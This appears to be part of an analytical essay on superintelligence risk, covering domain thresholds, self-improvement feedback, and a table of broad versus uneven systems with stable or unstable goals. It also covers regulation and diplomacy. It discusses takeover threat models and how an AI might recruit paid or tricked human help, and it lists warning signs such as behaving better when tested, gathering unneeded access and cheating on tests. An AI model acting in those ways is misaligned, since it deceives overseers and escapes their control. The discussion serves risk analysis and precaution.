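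They also call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". This objection, like Pinker's, is a weak reason to dismiss the risk, because a system that beat people at every task would clearly be superintelligent. They argue more convincingly that a system's abilities don't determine how much power people give it. But a capable system might also take power that nobody gave it.

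### How many skills would be enough?

Dung notes that an AI that isn't a superintelligence might still be able to overpower humanity if it were superior in some strategically important domains. This is plausible for causing a catastrophe, since one exceptional ability, such as designing a pathogen, might be enough. Taking and keeping control of the world would require a wider range of abilities. For example, an AI that got rid of the people who run power stations would soon have to run the stations and make the spare parts itself.

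Suppose that taking control requires five abilities, and that an AI has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at each of four but only a 20 per cent chance at the fifth. If the chances are independent, its overall chance is 0.99⁴ × 0.2, or about 19 per cent. Perfecting the four strong abilities would only raise this to 20 per cent. But if the AI could raise its chance at the fifth to 80 per cent with help from someone it paid or tricked, its overall chance would rise to about 77 per cent. Uneven abilities therefore protect people only where the AI can't get help, and not against a disaster that requires just one of its strong abilities.

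The forum post *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* argues that there are exactly eight basic ways for a mind to respond to constraints, and that more computing power adds speed and breadth but not a ninth way. Even if that were true, a machine that hacks a thousand times faster than any person would still be dangerous.

AI companies already judge danger by domain. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber abilities, the level above High, and said it would limit access to the full abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached one of its chemical and biological thresholds but not the next. Neither company had to decide how intelligent its model was overall. A single score would have been less useful, because hacking and biological weapons require different safeguards.

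But each domain has the same problem on a smaller scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman insight with surprising errors even within a single domain. A model might be very good at finding software flaws but careless about covering its tracks, and someone has to decide how much each counts towards its cyber level. A model could also fall just below every threshold and still be dangerous because of how its abilities combine. Thresholds also measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it tends to do. A moderately capable model that ignores its instructions may need tighter limits than a more capable one that follows them.

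### AI that improves AI

As the example of software and chip design showed, an intelligence explosion doesn't require a general scale either. Skill at AI research could be enough, even if the systems were bad at law or poetry. Suppose AI's help adds 10 points to some measure of that skill, and each gain leads to another r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never add up to more than 20. If r is 1.2, they are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and keep growing until something such as chips or electricity runs out.

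Whether they stayed hopeless would depend on which of Epoch AI's two worlds is real. In the "deep" world, better research methods would probably improve most abilities together. In the "contingent" world, AI researchers could presumably do much of the work of training each ability separately, but this would take longer and give people more chances to notice.

Human work can also limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of the research for a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish 1.33 times as fast. If AI did nine-tenths instantly, the project would finish ten times as fast.

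The latest evidence suggests that AI is doing much more of the work in AI research but hasn't yet clearly sped up progress. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", but more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Strong feedback should make progress accelerate, yet the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. There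 could still be some feedback if its effect is being offset by the remaining problems getting harder.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. Their argument is persuasive about the economy, where a hospital may need years to change its procedures, however good the software is. It is less reassuring about attacks, since an AI breaking into the hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for new procedures. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI designs a better one.

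### Four kinds of system

Combining the two disputes gives four kinds of system. In the table, "broad" means better than people at nearly everything, and "uneven" means much better at some things and worse at others. Stable goals are those that persist across tasks and prompts. The table covers only stable goals that conflict with human interests, since a capable AI with stable, benign goals would be very welcome.

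| System | Likely harm | Warning signs | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, stable goals | Takeover | Pursues the same aim in unrelated tasks; behaves better when it detects a test; collects access it doesn't need | Don't build it until people can check its goals; international limits on development |
| Broad, unstable goals | Large accidents; misuse on a large scale | Reverses its own decisions on long projects; changes its aims when the wording changes | Human approval for irreversible actions; independent checks; gradual release |
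| Uneven, stable goals | Serious harm in the domains where it excels | Rapid gains in a dangerous skill; persistent cheating on tests | Thresholds by domain; isolation; least privilege |
| Uneven, unstable goals | Frequent accidents; misuse | Strange mistakes on easy tasks; users can talk it out of refusals | Monitoring; ordinary security; backup systems; legal liability |

Someone who doubts that AI will ever surpass people at nearly everything will plan for systems that are strong at some tasks and weak at others, and someone who doubts that it will have coherent goals will plan for erratic behavior. Both still have to plan for harm, but the kind of harm differs, and some precautions work against only one kind. For example, asking ten copies of an AI to vote on a plan will catch many erratic mistakes, but if all ten have the same harmful goal, they will vote for the same harmful plan. Misuse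 is a greater concern when an AI has no steady goals of its own, because it may readily adopt a criminal's goals, whereas an AI with fixed goals would be unreliable for a criminal to use.

Today's systems are uneven, but it is harder to say how stable their goals are. Their preferences can change when the options are reordered or the system is told to feel afraid, yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued much the same aim for days. The same model might therefore belong in different rows depending on its job. If AI systems start to run projects that last for years, goals that last only as long as a project will be nearly as worrying as permanent ones.

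### The word in law and diplomacy

In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

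This is clear enough for a petition, since nearly everyone would agree that it covers certain systems. It would be harder to enforce as a law, because a regulator would have to act before the system was finished and so couldn't simply test it. Read literally, the ban would also allow an AI that could shut down a country's electricity supply but was bad at teaching children to read. People who mainly fear a takeover may find this acceptable, but anyone worried about harm from an AI that excels in only one area would want a much lower limit.

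Laws can restrict powerful AI without mentioning superintelligence. The safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose laws like this, though a legal scholar writing in Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. According to the scholar, they think whatever people do now to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to be aimed at the wrong thing. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules for systems nobody has seen. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report accidents or let outsiders test their models, which would provide the information later rules will need.

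The dispute also affects who should have access to powerful AI. *AI as Normal Technology* favours making society more resilient over stopping AI from spreading, because restricting it to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. This approach makes sense if the main danger is many people misusing fairly capable systems. If a single copy of a broadly capable system with harmful goals could take over, the case for restricting access seems much stronger, even though doing so concentrates power.

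Diplomats have so far managed without an agreed term. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese government's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters little while the two countries are only talking. It may even help, because neither has to accept the other's view of how AI will develop. It would matter if they agreed on limits, because a limit on superintelligence might not affect any existing model, while a limit on AI could cover anything from chatbots to factory robots. The US also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, which should be easier to agree on because officials can recognise a cyberattack without defining superintelligence.

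### Evidence that should change minds

People who expect a takeover should worry less if agents that work for weeks keep changing their aims whenever their instructions or colleagues change. They should also worry less if developers can contain very capable agents even when skilled testers try to help the agents escape. An intelligence explosion would look less likely if AI came to do most of the research at a leading company and progress continued at the same pace.

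Anyone who thinks AI's uneven abilities will protect people would have reason to worry if a model reached expert level at hacking, biology and persuasion without specific training in each. That would suggest its remaining weaknesses might disappear quickly too. Even if they didn't, they would offer little protection if AI systems routinely paid people or used other programs to do what they couldn't.

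People who rely on AI being incoherent would have reason to worry if a model pursued the same aim across unrelated tasks when doing so couldn't raise its score, especially if the aim survived further training. The July attack didn't show whether the agents would keep their aim after the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far surpass people at few real-world tasks, as it did in chess, and forecasting is one of their two examples of a task where it won't. An AI that, working alone, consistently out-forecast trained teams with good software would therefore be important evidence against their position. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, so this result should make them reconsider more than their view of forecasting.
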